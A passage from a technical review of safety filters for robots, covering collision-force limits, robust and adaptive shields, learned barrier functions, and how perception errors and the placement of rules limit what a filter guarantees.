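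The formula treats the body part as a spring between two masses. When a mass m hits a spring of stiffness k at speed v, the spring compresses until it has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so ½mv² = F²/(2k), and the peak force is F = v√(km). If the robot and the body part can both move, the combined mass 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H) takes the place of m, where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the body part's. Solving for the speed gives

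v ≤ (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The specification approximates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, calculate the speed limit for contact with the back of a hand. The hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, so 75 newtons compress it by a millimetre. The permitted force is 140 newtons if the robot traps the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 280 newtons for a brief impact. Their UR10e arm has about 30 kg of moving parts, so m_R is half that, 15 kg. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so m_H is treated as infinite. The speed limit is then 0.13 metres a second for trapping and 0.26 for a brief impact. If a 5.6 kg arm is free to recoil, the limit for a brief impact rises to about 0.51.

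Payload is a direct input to this formula. If the UR10e picks up a 5 kg part and nobody updates the software, it keeps moving at 0.13 metres a second with an effective mass of 20 kg. The predicted force on a trapped hand rises from 140 to about 162 newtons. The error is smaller than in the braking case because force grows only with the square root of mass.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) absorbed most of the 2016 specification into Part 2 (ISO 10218-2). Its requirements include a clause on power and force limiting, but the contact limits are in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance. The annex on the separation distance between robot and person is "normative", or binding. The standard protects working adults in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a robot carrying cups around someone's kitchen.

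#### Predicted and measured forces

Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa down onto a force-measuring device 934 times, at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 metres a second. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% depending on where in its workspace the robot struck. The force was highest when the robot struck low down and close to its base. The formula has no term for position, so it gives the same result everywhere.

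The equation that Svarny and colleagues fitted to the UR10e's impacts gives a force of about 450 newtons at 61 cm from the base and about 270 at 89 cm, when the arm is moving at 0.3 metres a second, 14 cm above the level of the base. The standard formula gives 318 newtons at both distances, so it dangerously underestimates the force at 61 cm and is stricter than necessary at 89 cm. This is probably because the arm's effective mass in an impact depends on its posture, though Svarny and colleagues leave open whether that explains the whole pattern.

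The robots' reactions to contact also mattered. The UR10e's built-in controller bounced the arm back off the device, so it never trapped anything, while the KUKA kept pressing in a fading oscillation. Svarny and colleagues argue that the 280 newton limit could therefore apply to the UR10e even above a table. At one spot 80 cm out and 40 cm up, that would permit a speed of 0.36 metres a second, nearly three times the 0.13 given by the formula. Copying that speed would be risky because it depends on a proprietary reaction that a software update could change.

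In other experiments, the formula was too cautious. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the force of brief impacts at 0.2 to 0.7 metres a second never exceeded 280 newtons, even with an industrial KUKA arm that did not detect the collision. The formula predicted the results for padded robots better once it included the softness of the padding.

In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024; final version 2026), Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann use an effective mass, computed for each link, posture and direction of movement, instead of half the robot's moving mass. A touch-sensitive skin on the arm detects which part has hit something. The software then estimates the force and stops the robot only if the estimate is above the limit. In a mock picking task at 0.6 metres a second, the average time was 8 seconds,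 compared with 14.5 seconds when the robot stopped at every touch.

Rustler and colleagues checked their force estimates with 60 impacts on a fixed measuring device at 0.4 metres a second. Their method predicted 175 newtons, and a version based on half the moving mass predicted 210. The device recorded 98 ± 44 newtons through a layer of foam, which they convert to about 117 ± 53 without it. They call both estimates conservative, which is true for the average impact, but an impact two standard deviations above average would reach about 223 newtons, more than either estimate and well over the 140 newton limit. They say that a real installation needs more precise measurements, and that a payload missing from the model makes the estimates too low.

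Because the arm takes time to stop, stopping after contact can prevent a long squeeze, but only the approach speed can limit the first impact. The median time from detecting a contact to standstill was 0.22 seconds. Rustler and colleagues judged from video that the robot was in contact with a hanging bucket for only 20 to 40 milliseconds, so the peak force had passed long before the arm stopped.

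Svarny and colleagues suggest measuring impact forces on site. Impacts at nine positions and three speeds were enough to fit a model that underestimated the UR10e's force by at most 3.7% and the KUKA's by at most 9.3%. The fit holds only for the robot that was measured, striking downwards with the same part of its arm. This is probably the best method available for a fixed factory task, but a household robot with a learned policy may strike from any direction.

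### Planning for the worst case

The simplest repair is to add a margin for the error to the rule. For the creeping base, the filter can require u ≥ −αh + δ, and the original guarantee then holds even under the largest allowed disturbance. However, when the base doesn't creep, the gripper stops δ/α, or 2 cm, too early.

For the wheeled robot, the engineer can assume that the brakes are always at their weakest, slowing the robot by only 1.5 metres per second squared. Stopping within 60 cm then limits its speed to 1.2 metres a second, compared with 1.62 under the optimistic model. The robot loses a quarter of its top speed on every trip to be safe on the rare trip over a wet floor. It is safe only if the brakes never perform worse than assumed, so a worst-case filter still depends on a correct claim about the robot, though a less precise one.

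Some errors are matters of chance. A wheel may slip on one command in ten, say, so that the robot ends up in a different place from the one its model predicts. A shield that treats every possible slip as certain may leave the robot nothing to do, and one that uses an estimated slip rate depends on the estimate. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, use a range for each probability:

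1. They try every action in every state of a simulator many times and count where it leads.
2. They turn each count into a confidence interval. If a robot slipped in 10 of 100 trials, the 95% interval for its slip rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 trials, it runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. (The shield needs all its intervals to hold at once, so each one has to be wider than this.)
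3. They treat the choice of probabilities within the intervals as an opponent's move, and compute the worst chance of an eventual violation from each state.
4. The shield gives the robot a budget for that chance, such as 5%, and permits only choices that keep the worst case within what is left.

Every policy the shield allows provably meets the budget if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. Under further conditions, the shield also provably excludes almost nothing safe.

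The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. In the grid world and in one version of Pacman, the agent's moves slipped 10% of the time. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever there was enough data to build them. Shields built on single best estimates often fell short of that level with small and moderate samples, although they frequently scored higher on the task. With few samples, the robust shields lowered task scores, and in the slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide to build one.

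Two details weaken this evidence. Each safety rate came from 15 evaluation episodes per run, averaged over three runs, which is too few to confirm a 95% requirement. The required safety level was also only 50% in several tasks, including slippery Pacman. A shield that meets a 50% requirement is correct in the theorem's sense, but it is not safe enough to protect people from a robot.

The method still assumes that the samples describe the real robot. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set their confidence at 95%, so they accept up to a 5% chance that some true probability lies outside its interval. No number of trials can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible, so the method also requires knowing in advance either which outcomes can occur or how rare the rarest one is. The data requirement is harder to meet on a physical robot. Pacman's simplified model has 4,624 states, so sampling each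 one 1,000 times would take about 4.6 million moves for every available action, including the dangerous ones. In practice the samples have to come from a simulator, and the intervals then cover the probabilities on the simulated floor, which may differ from those on the real one.

### Learning the parameters while running

A robot that starts with pessimistic assumptions can relax them as it measures its own behaviour. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this for traffic lights. The software tracked how queues of cars developed, re-estimated the probabilities, and periodically recomputed the shield. But it used a single estimate of each probability, with no allowance for error, and the shield was designed to keep average penalties low.

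Feng and colleagues add a guarantee by bounding the unknown constants in the robot's model. In one of their models, a train's true acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking those bounds guarantee. Suppose the wheeled robot is commanded to brake at 3 metres per second squared. If θ might be as low as 0.6 and φ as high as 0.3, guaranteed braking is 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.5 metres per second squared, and the speed limit for stopping in 60 cm is 1.2 metres per second. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, guaranteed braking rises to 2.6 and the speed limit to about 1.5.

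The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared and the engineer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error. A bound from a single reading needs a safety allowance of 0.95 metres per second squared, but one from the average of 25 readings needs only 0.19. Each update uses up part of a fixed total risk, and when that runs out the bounds stop changing.

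A learned program may choose which readings to average, but it has to choose before it sees their values, and it cannot reuse a reading in a later update. Otherwise it could select only the favorable readings and wrongly conclude that the brakes were excellent.

The tests were simulations of trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another. The table gives the average score on each task (higher is better) and the average number of crashes during training without a shield. The fixed shield keeps its initial worst-case bounds throughout, so its scores also show how much a purely pessimistic margin lowers performance.

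| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train, smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot finding a bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

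There were no crashes with either kind of shield, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the score that the fixed one lost. In the bridge task, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning to cross at all. The extra computation never lengthened training by more than 15%.

The zeros mainly confirm that the software does what the theorem guarantees. The theorem requires what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, one whose true behaviour fits the model for some value of the unknowns, and their simulators met that requirement. On a real robot, somebody has to justify the form of the equation, the size of the sensor noise, and the limit on how quickly a slope can change along the track.

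The bounds on constants like θ and φ also only tighten. This is sound as long as the actual values don't change, but if a robot measures its brakes while empty and then picks up 40 kg, its bounds are no longer correct. The engineer would have to reset them whenever the load changes.

### Checking that the model still fits

Another approach is to keep the model unchanged and monitor for when it stops being accurate. ModelPlex, a tool that works with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives monitoring programs from a model that an engineer has already proved safe. One type of monitor checks each proposed action against the proved controller, and Feng and colleagues use the same idea in their shields. Another type checks the model by comparing successive sensor readings with what its equations allow.

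Suppose the wheeled robot's speed readings come 0.05 seconds apart. Under full braking at 3 metres per second squared, its speed should fall by 0.15 metres per second between readings. If it falls by only 0.075, the monitor reports that the robot is not moving as its model predicts. The speed sensor has to be accurate enough to distinguish between these two changes, or the monitor will either raise false alarms or miss the fault.

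If a robot starts braking at the last moment its model allows, it is already braking as hard as it can when the monitor raises an alarm, so the alarm cannot shorten the stop. The monitor is much more useful if the robot brakes briefly at low speed after picking up each load, while there is still plenty of room. This still assumes that the mismatch becomes visible before it becomes dangerous. The shield experiments did not test that assumption, because the simulated vehicles never departed from their models.

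### Learning the barrier from images

For some hazards, nobody can write the equations. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on lifting an open bag of small sweets without spilling them. There is no realistic prospect of a formula for how the bag folds and when the sweets slide out.

The method first trains a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled". A second network learns a safety margin from these labels, and reinforcement learning turns the margin into a barrier function that scores how safe an action will be in the long run. At each step the software samples thousands of candidate actions, discards those that would reduce the barrier's value too quickly, and picks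 the remaining one closest to the policy's own action.

Two problems had prevented earlier versions from working as barriers. The output of a network trained only to separate spills from non-spills tends to jump from "safe" to "unsafe" at the boundary, so the filter gets no warning until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes during training, which produced a gradual slope. The barrier had also learned mainly from cautious movements and was inaccurate on the ordinary ones it would later have to score, so they trained it on a mixture of both.

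Each method had 60 trials from three starting arrangements. The unfiltered policy, whose training deliberately included unsafe demonstrations, spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. An older filter that switches to a separate safety policy when danger is near prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. The robot stalled in the other 20% of trials, all from one starting arrangement in which the filter sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike its training data.

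Of the methods discussed here, this one deals with the hazard that is hardest to describe, and it is the only one without a theorem behind its safety claim. Nakamura and colleagues say that their reliance on learned representations, learned dynamics and approximate reinforcement learning rules out formal guarantees. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of about 5%, and even that estimate applies only to bags and positions similar to those tested. The method still has a model of how the robot and the bag move, but that model is now a neural network, so nobody can read off its braking rate and compare it with the real one.

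## What happens when perception gives the rule wrong facts?

Even with perfect equations for the arm, a filter needs the laptop's location. Cameras and a chain of programs provide it by turning the word "laptop" into a region of space. If that region is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong region, even though the proof about h still holds.

### From a word to a region

Brunke and colleagues built the regions for their cup experiment before the arm moved. They recorded each static scene in 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images. A segmentation program separated the images into objects, and a second program labelled each object with the closest match from a fixed list of category names. The language model used those names to choose which relations to forbid. The depth readings determined where the forbidden surface went, and the filter receives only that surface.

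An error at any stage changes the surface. The examples below are invented.

| Stage | Error | What the filter then enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The program labels a closed laptop "tray" | No forbidden space above it, because water over a tray is harmless |
| Hazard judgement | The language model leaves out "above" for the laptop | Collision avoidance only |
| Location | Someone has knocked the camera round by 2 degrees | A region of the right shape, about 5 cm off at a distance of 1.5 m |
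| Depth | The camera gets no reading from the glossy screen | A region above the keyboard only |
| Timing | Someone slides the laptop 20 cm along after the recording | A region above bare table |

In every row, the arm can keep h at zero or above while water drips on the laptop. Brunke and colleagues counted violations of the regions their own software had defined, so their count of zero would not include such errors.

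They did test the hazard judgement separately, on more than 50 reference rules. GPT-4o found 99% of these rules, but only 60% of those it proposed were in the reference set, so it mostly erred towards caution. They had adjusted the prompt until the accuracy satisfied them, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy.

Newer models are good at judging whether carrying one object near another is risky. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) tested three, which agreed with human ratings on 27, 28 and 29 of 30 pairs of objects. All three got the same pair wrong, so a majority vote would not have caught that error. Finding the objects involved a trade-off between missing real objects and detecting spurious ones. In six scenes with 31 objects, the slowest of three segmentation programs missed two objects and detected no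 spurious ones, while the fastest missed none but detected spurious objects in all six scenes.

Lee and colleagues also let the robot carry water above a laptop if something solid shields the laptop. In one test, a table over the laptop cut the computed risk at a point above it by a factor of more than 300,000. That is sensible if the table exists, but a false surface in the depth data would lower the computed risk just as much, and the robot could then carry water over an unshielded laptop.

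Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, measured the effect of perception by training similar filters on true object positions from a simulator and on camera images. In 50 scenes, a simulated arm wiped a table while avoiding named objects. Without a filter, it hit a named object in 84% of scenes. Filters specialised for each object reduced this to 18% with true positions, but only to 58% with camera images. The gap was smaller in a pick-and-place task, where the rates were 48% with true positions and 56% with images. These filters are learned and have no safety guarantee, so many collisions remained even with true positions.

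### CORE: rules inferred on the spot

A map made in advance is no use to a robot entering a building for the first time. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, published in February 2026, describe a system called CORE for this case. The robot starts with general guidance and four spatial relations ("on", "near", "around" and "between"), but no map and no list of local hazards. It then repeats four steps:

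1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules for what it finds. In a hospital corridor it might mark "on floor" as safe and "around wet-floor sign" as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones it can mark "between cones" as unsafe.
2. A segmentation program finds the matching pixels. For "around" it widens the object's outline, and for "between" it fills the gaps.
3. Depth readings project the pixels onto a floor grid of 20 cm squares. Each square keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points, and the robot may enter it if at least half are safe.
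4. The function h is the distance to the edge of the permitted area, with a negative sign outside it. A control barrier function then corrects the robot's velocity.

Small choices in the middle steps move the boundary. CORE widens outlines with a 50-pixel brush, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. With the real robot's camera, that is about 14 cm at a distance of 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m, so the width of the buffer around a sign depends on where the robot stood when it took the picture. Early mistakes also keep affecting the running count. If each image adds 20 points to a square beside the sign and the model overlooks the sign in the first two images, the square has 40 points wrongly labelled safe, and it takes three correct images to outnumber them.

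#### What the trials found

Ravichandran and colleagues simulated a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half of the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards a hazard, such as a coned-off area or a forklift, and the filter had to keep the robot from entering it. In the other half, the route was safe and the filter had to let the robot finish. All four methods in the table used the same kind of barrier filter and differed in the facts they gave it.

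| Source of the rules | All 60 trials | 30 safe routes | 30 unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules fixed in advance by a language model | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance alone | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

Obstacle avoidance let the robot into every hazard and scores 50% only because half of the routes needed no protection. The rules fixed in advance stopped only five of the 30 unsafe runs because they were too generic.

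CORE failed three times. In two runs, the model did not supply the right rule in time. In one of these, in the hospital, the model listed a trash can and a table and labeled the floor traversable, but omitted a wet-floor sign visible in the image. The third failure was a grounding error caused by noise in the depth data, which produced a false obstacle in the robot's path.

The researchers then ran 30 lab trials with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of them, at the same rate on safe and unsafe routes. One of the four failures came from an overcautious rule, and the other three came from misplaced boundaries or objects that the software had misidentified. Across all 90 simulated and real trials, the filter never failed to enforce the boundary it had received. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues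 (2026) take this as a sign that even a reliable filter cannot protect against a relationship its rule does not capture.

The samples are small, and the difference between CORE and the version with correct rules, two runs in 60, could easily be chance. Two failures on 30 unsafe routes give a 95% interval of about 1% to 22% for the true failure rate, and Spot's four failures in 30 give an interval of about 4% to 31%. The 30 unsafe simulated runs were six tasks repeated five times from different starting points, so they are weaker evidence about new buildings than 30 different tasks would be. But the difference between CORE and rules fixed in advance, 28 successes against 5, is too large to be chance.

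### How far the robot travels between rule updates

CORE's proof assumes that an update to the map never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. In practice, the cameras and the model have to detect each hazard before the robot enters it. If they detect it late, h jumps from positive to negative, and the filter can only steer the robot back out. At CORE's setting for α, 0.25 per second, the condition allows the robot to take 2.8 seconds to halve the intrusion.

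The filter corrects the velocity ten times a second, but the vision-language model takes 4.1 seconds to answer. Until the next answer arrives, the filter enforces rules based on an older image. In the failed runs, the model produced the correct rule too late to help.

The guarantee assumes that no unsafe area lies within 4 m of the robot at the start. The table shows how much of this safe radius the robot uses up while the model is working.

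| Speed | Distance in 4.1 s | Share of the 4 m radius | Complete updates before 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.82 m | 21% | 4 |
| 0.35 m/s | 1.44 m | 36% | 2 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.05 m | 51% | 1 |
| 1.0 m/s | 4.10 m | 103% | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s | 6.15 m | 154% | 0 |

At 1 metre a second, slower than most people walk, the robot can cross the radius before it receives its first rule. The true delay is somewhat longer because it includes grounding, which turns the model's answer into a region on the map. The paper's appendix gives averages of 4.37 seconds for the model and 0.75 seconds for grounding. In those 5.1 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second covers 2.6 metres.

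### A guarantee with a 10% risk

Since the model sometimes misses hazards, Ravichandran and colleagues do not promise that the robot never enters one. They derive a probability. Let r be the distance in metres to the nearest hazard that the robot has not detected, and give the situation a score of

1/(r + 0.1)

The score is 0.24 when the hazard is 4 m away, 1 at 90 cm, and 10 when the robot reaches it. If the average score over many runs is at most 1, then at most 10% of the runs can have a score of 10, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. Ville's inequality extends this limit from a single moment to the whole journey, as long as the expected score does not rise. Driving forward raises the expected score, and each new look lowers it because an undetected hazard becomes less likely. The calculation therefore gives a maximum speed for a given rate of looking.

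The researchers tested the model on 100 images. It produced the right unsafe rules 85% of the time, and they used 75% as a cautious lower bound. They assumed a top speed of 0.35 metres a second and a delay of about 3 seconds, which allows three observations in 4 m. From these figures, they certified that at least 90% of journeys will stay out of unsafe areas. That may be acceptable for a patch of wet floor, but it permits five entries a day for a robot that makes 50 daily trips past hazards.

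The calculation also assumes better performance than the system delivers. With the measured delay of 4.1 seconds, the robot completes only two looks in 4 m. CORE discards depth measurements closer than 3 m because nearby objects block the camera's view, but the calculation places the second and third looks at about 2.7 and 1.3 m. If those distances are taken literally, neither look could add a hazard to the map.

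The most doubtful assumption is that misses are independent. If each look has an independent 25% chance of missing the sign, the model will miss it on all three looks 1.6% of the time. But a model that overlooks a sign because of glare will probably overlook it again a few seconds later. Suppose the model never recognises the hazard in 10% of scenes and recognises it 83% of the time in the rest. The average is still about 75% per look, but all three looks fail in 10.4% of scenes, and even a hundred looks would all fail in 10%.

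Ravichandran and colleagues know about this problem, and their theorem lets the engineer set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes where the model is unreliable. In the main text they reserve a third of the risk for these scenes. In the appendix, where they compute the certificate, they reserve none and admit that this is not conservative. According to the appendix, the guarantee drops from 90% of journeys to 75% if all misses persist. They offer a 93.3% success rate on unsafe simulated routes as validation, but that rate is compatible with either figure.

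Research on tracking road vehicles found the same pattern years earlier. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes repeated misses to hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one frame to the next. Remembering objects between frames helps only if the detector finds them at least once. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) tried this on video and recovered very few misses, because the detector seldom found an animal in one frame and then lost it in the next several.

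### Barriers that allow for measurement error

If the robot has found the object but is unsure exactly where it is, the filter can allow for the error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tightened the barrier condition by an amount that grows with the largest possible error. Take the gripper again, with h = d − 0.10 and α at 2 per second, and suppose the measured distance may be wrong by up to ε. Their general condition then reduces to

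u ≥ −α(ĥ − ε)

where ĥ is the value of h computed from the measured distance. With an ε of 5 cm, the gripper may approach at 30 cm a second from a measured 30 cm, where the ordinary filter would allow 40. It stops at a measured 15 cm, so the true distance is never below 10. For more complicated robots the condition has a further term that penalises large commands, because an error in position can also mean an error about which way a command will push h.

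The proof holds only if the error has a known limit and each sensor reading corresponds to exactly one state of the world. The second condition fails when a cupboard could hide a person, because the camera image is the same whether or not anyone is behind it.

Large estimation errors can cause problems even when their maximum size is known. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that earlier filters that add a safety term at the estimated position allow more collisions as the error grows. Earlier filters that require a command to be safe for every possible position may make the robot waver in front of an obstacle, because some positions require passing on the left and others on the right. In simulations of a small drone with large position errors, an ordinary barrier filter collided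 in 17.7% of runs and three older robust versions in 3.8% to 15.7%. Two new versions had no collisions in 1,000 runs each.

Rober and colleagues also tried one of the new filters on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided two obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the new one. The new filter uses a learned correction and has no formal guarantee. The researchers had set its error limit to cover both errors, and a motion-capture system had given the robot the obstacles' positions at the start. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can handle uncertainty about the robot's own position, but not that it can handle an obstacle missing from the map.

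Engineers often set the error limit using *conformal prediction*. They record many runs with known true positions, sort the errors, and choose a limit that, say, 95% of the runs stay below. A new run under the same conditions will stay below that limit with about the same probability. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), perception errors grew towards the edge of the camera's view, so the method sets a separate limit for each zone. The method assumes that the controller, the sensors and the type of environment stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that such guarantees weaken when hardware wears, sensors drift or surroundings change, and also because successive robot measurements depend on one another.

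None of these limits applies to an object that the robot has not detected, since it has no measured position to be wrong about. Such gaps can be large. For its planning tests, *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) took from earlier research a laser scanner that misses glass 18.8% of the time and obstructions that hide 57.5% of obstacles. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, extend calibration to where objects will be after a fall or a push, but again only for a specified set of objects. (Filters for hazards that move raise further problems of reach.)

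A detector's confidence is a poor substitute for a calibrated limit. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) examined 973 detections and found that margins based on confidence would have been smallest for the closest and most safety-critical class of object. Its system also does not assume that space is free when an image has no detections. This is a better default, but it would not have helped in the hospital corridor, where CORE correctly recognised the floor and missed only the sign that showed it was dangerous.

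### Running the slow model beside the fast one

The 4.1-second delay is partly a design choice, because CORE's model writes out its reasoning and a list of rules. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) ask a smaller model for a single number between 0 and 1 that rates how strongly the robot should yield to what it sees. They read the number from the probabilities of the model's next token without waiting for a full answer. This takes 0.158 seconds on average, during which a robot travelling at 0.5 metres a second moves 8 cm.

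The model runs alongside the control loop, which repeats 60 times a second using the model's latest number. A higher number lowers α, so the robot approaches more slowly. A separate limit based on distance and speed caps α whatever the model outputs. If the number is more than 1.8 seconds old, the robot ignores it and uses only the cap. In simulations with identical geometry, the robot left 40.5 cm more room around a person than around a harmless object, while filters without the visual signal treated the two alike.

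If the number is wrong, the robot therefore loses some extra clearance, but the basic collision rule still applies. However, the method relies on other sensors for the obstacle's position and size, so it can make the robot more careful around something already on the map but cannot add a missing wet patch or row of cones. Chen and Chandra also report that the signal from small models weakens as scenes become more complex.

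### Slowing down and looking again

A robot can also slow down to get more perception updates over the same distance. If each update takes 4.1 seconds, the robot has to stay below about 0.33 metres a second to complete three within 4 m. Slowing down works well against delay and random misses, but it doesn't help with a persistent miss because the map is still wrong when the robot arrives.

A second model might catch what the first one overlooked, but only if their mistakes differ. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a vision-language model as a safety check on robot policies and found that the check inherited the model's blind spots. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven such models 250 images in which a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate model overall, recognised 56.4% of these failures. Two others recognised none but scored 100% on the images without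 a failure. Stronger models have appeared since, but overall accuracy would hide the same weakness in them, because a model that always answers "safe" is right in every scene without a hazard.

A robot is more likely to correct a persistent error by changing its view than by repeating the question. Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot identify the physical fact that safety depends on and move its camera to check it. Their example is a lamp whose cord may run through the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot can't see the cord's path, it should look from another side. If that fails, it should treat the fact as unknown, keep a restriction that is safe either way, or ask someone. They present this as a research agenda and have not tested it.

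The proposal requires the robot to detect when its perception is uncertain. If someone has left a newspaper over the laptop, the software may report a newspaper from every angle, with high confidence and an accurate position. Nothing then prompts the robot to look again, and the arm carries the cup directly over the laptop.

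## Which movements and commands can the rule reach?

Even a filter that has the exact positions of the laptop, the cup and the seated person can still let the robot do harm through a movement outside the filter's interface. The swinging elbow is one such movement, and opening the gripper can be another. If the policy opens the gripper halfway across the table, a filter that corrects only the hand's velocity can't keep the fingers closed, so the cup falls.

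### From plan steps to motor commands

The table compares the places where an engineer can put a rule.

| Where the rule acts | Information it has | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan step | Names of objects, order of steps, logical facts | Tilting the cup; carrying it before someone has moved the laptop | The arm's path within a step |
| Code call | The function, its inputs, the robot's reported state | A forbidden function, or a speed setting above the limit | What the function does once it has started |
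| Action token | Scores of the candidate actions, and a predicted next state for each | Any candidate whose predicted state breaks the rule | Body parts that the prediction leaves out |
| Action chunk | The intended movement for the next fraction of a second | A path that would cross the laptop several actions from now | Anything that moves into the path before the next check |
| Gripper motion | The hand's position, direction and speed | Approaching the person too fast | The elbow and upper arm; often the opening and closing of the fingers |
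| Joint or motor command | The angle and speed of every joint | Movement of any link whose shape the filter has on file | That the cup holds water, unless another program supplies this |

Kim and colleagues point out in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) that a valid plan may still produce unsafe actions, so their checker keeps running during execution. It tests some conditions before each action and others after it, and rejects every further action once it finds a violation. This helps if the actions are short. If "carry cup to far side" is a single action, the test after it comes too late to prevent a spill on the keyboard.

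Action chunks are harder to classify because they give the geometry of the robot's motion but commit the robot to it in advance. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filters a chunk's actions together, which produces fewer back-and-forth corrections than filtering them one at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) corrects the chunk while the policy is still generating it, so the remaining generation steps can adapt to the correction. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) keeps to the chunk's path and changes only how fast the robot follows it, so the policy doesn't end up in positions unlike those in its training data.

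Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, object that a filter acting only on chunks responds too slowly when something enters the workspace. A chunk of ten actions at 20 a second lasts half a second, and a hand moving at 1 metre a second covers 50 cm in that time. The objection applies to a filter that checks only when a new chunk arrives, but much less to the one in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, which repeats its check many times within each chunk.

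### Guarding only the gripper

AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, encloses the robot's hand and one obstacle in ellipsoids and keeps the two ellipsoids apart. They tested it on their benchmark SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle next to the object the robot must pick up and another with the obstacle in the robot's path. Each version has 50 random arrangements, for 1,600 runs in total.

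The policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. AEGIS also raised its task completion rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because fewer knocked-over obstacles hid or blocked its target. When the policy could move the hand but not rotate it, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9%.

The theorem behind AEGIS covers only the robot's hand and a single obstacle. Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception, but they acknowledge that the rest of the arm may also hit things.

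For example, suppose the robot lowers the cup towards the table while its forearm is above a wine glass. The elbow stays still, and the glass is halfway between the elbow and the gripper, 30 cm from each. If the gripper descends at 20 cm a second, the part of the forearm above the glass descends at 10 cm a second. With 3 cm of clearance, the forearm hits the glass after 0.3 seconds. A rule that keeps the gripper at least 10 cm from the glass doesn't prevent this, because the gripper never comes closer than about 30 cm.

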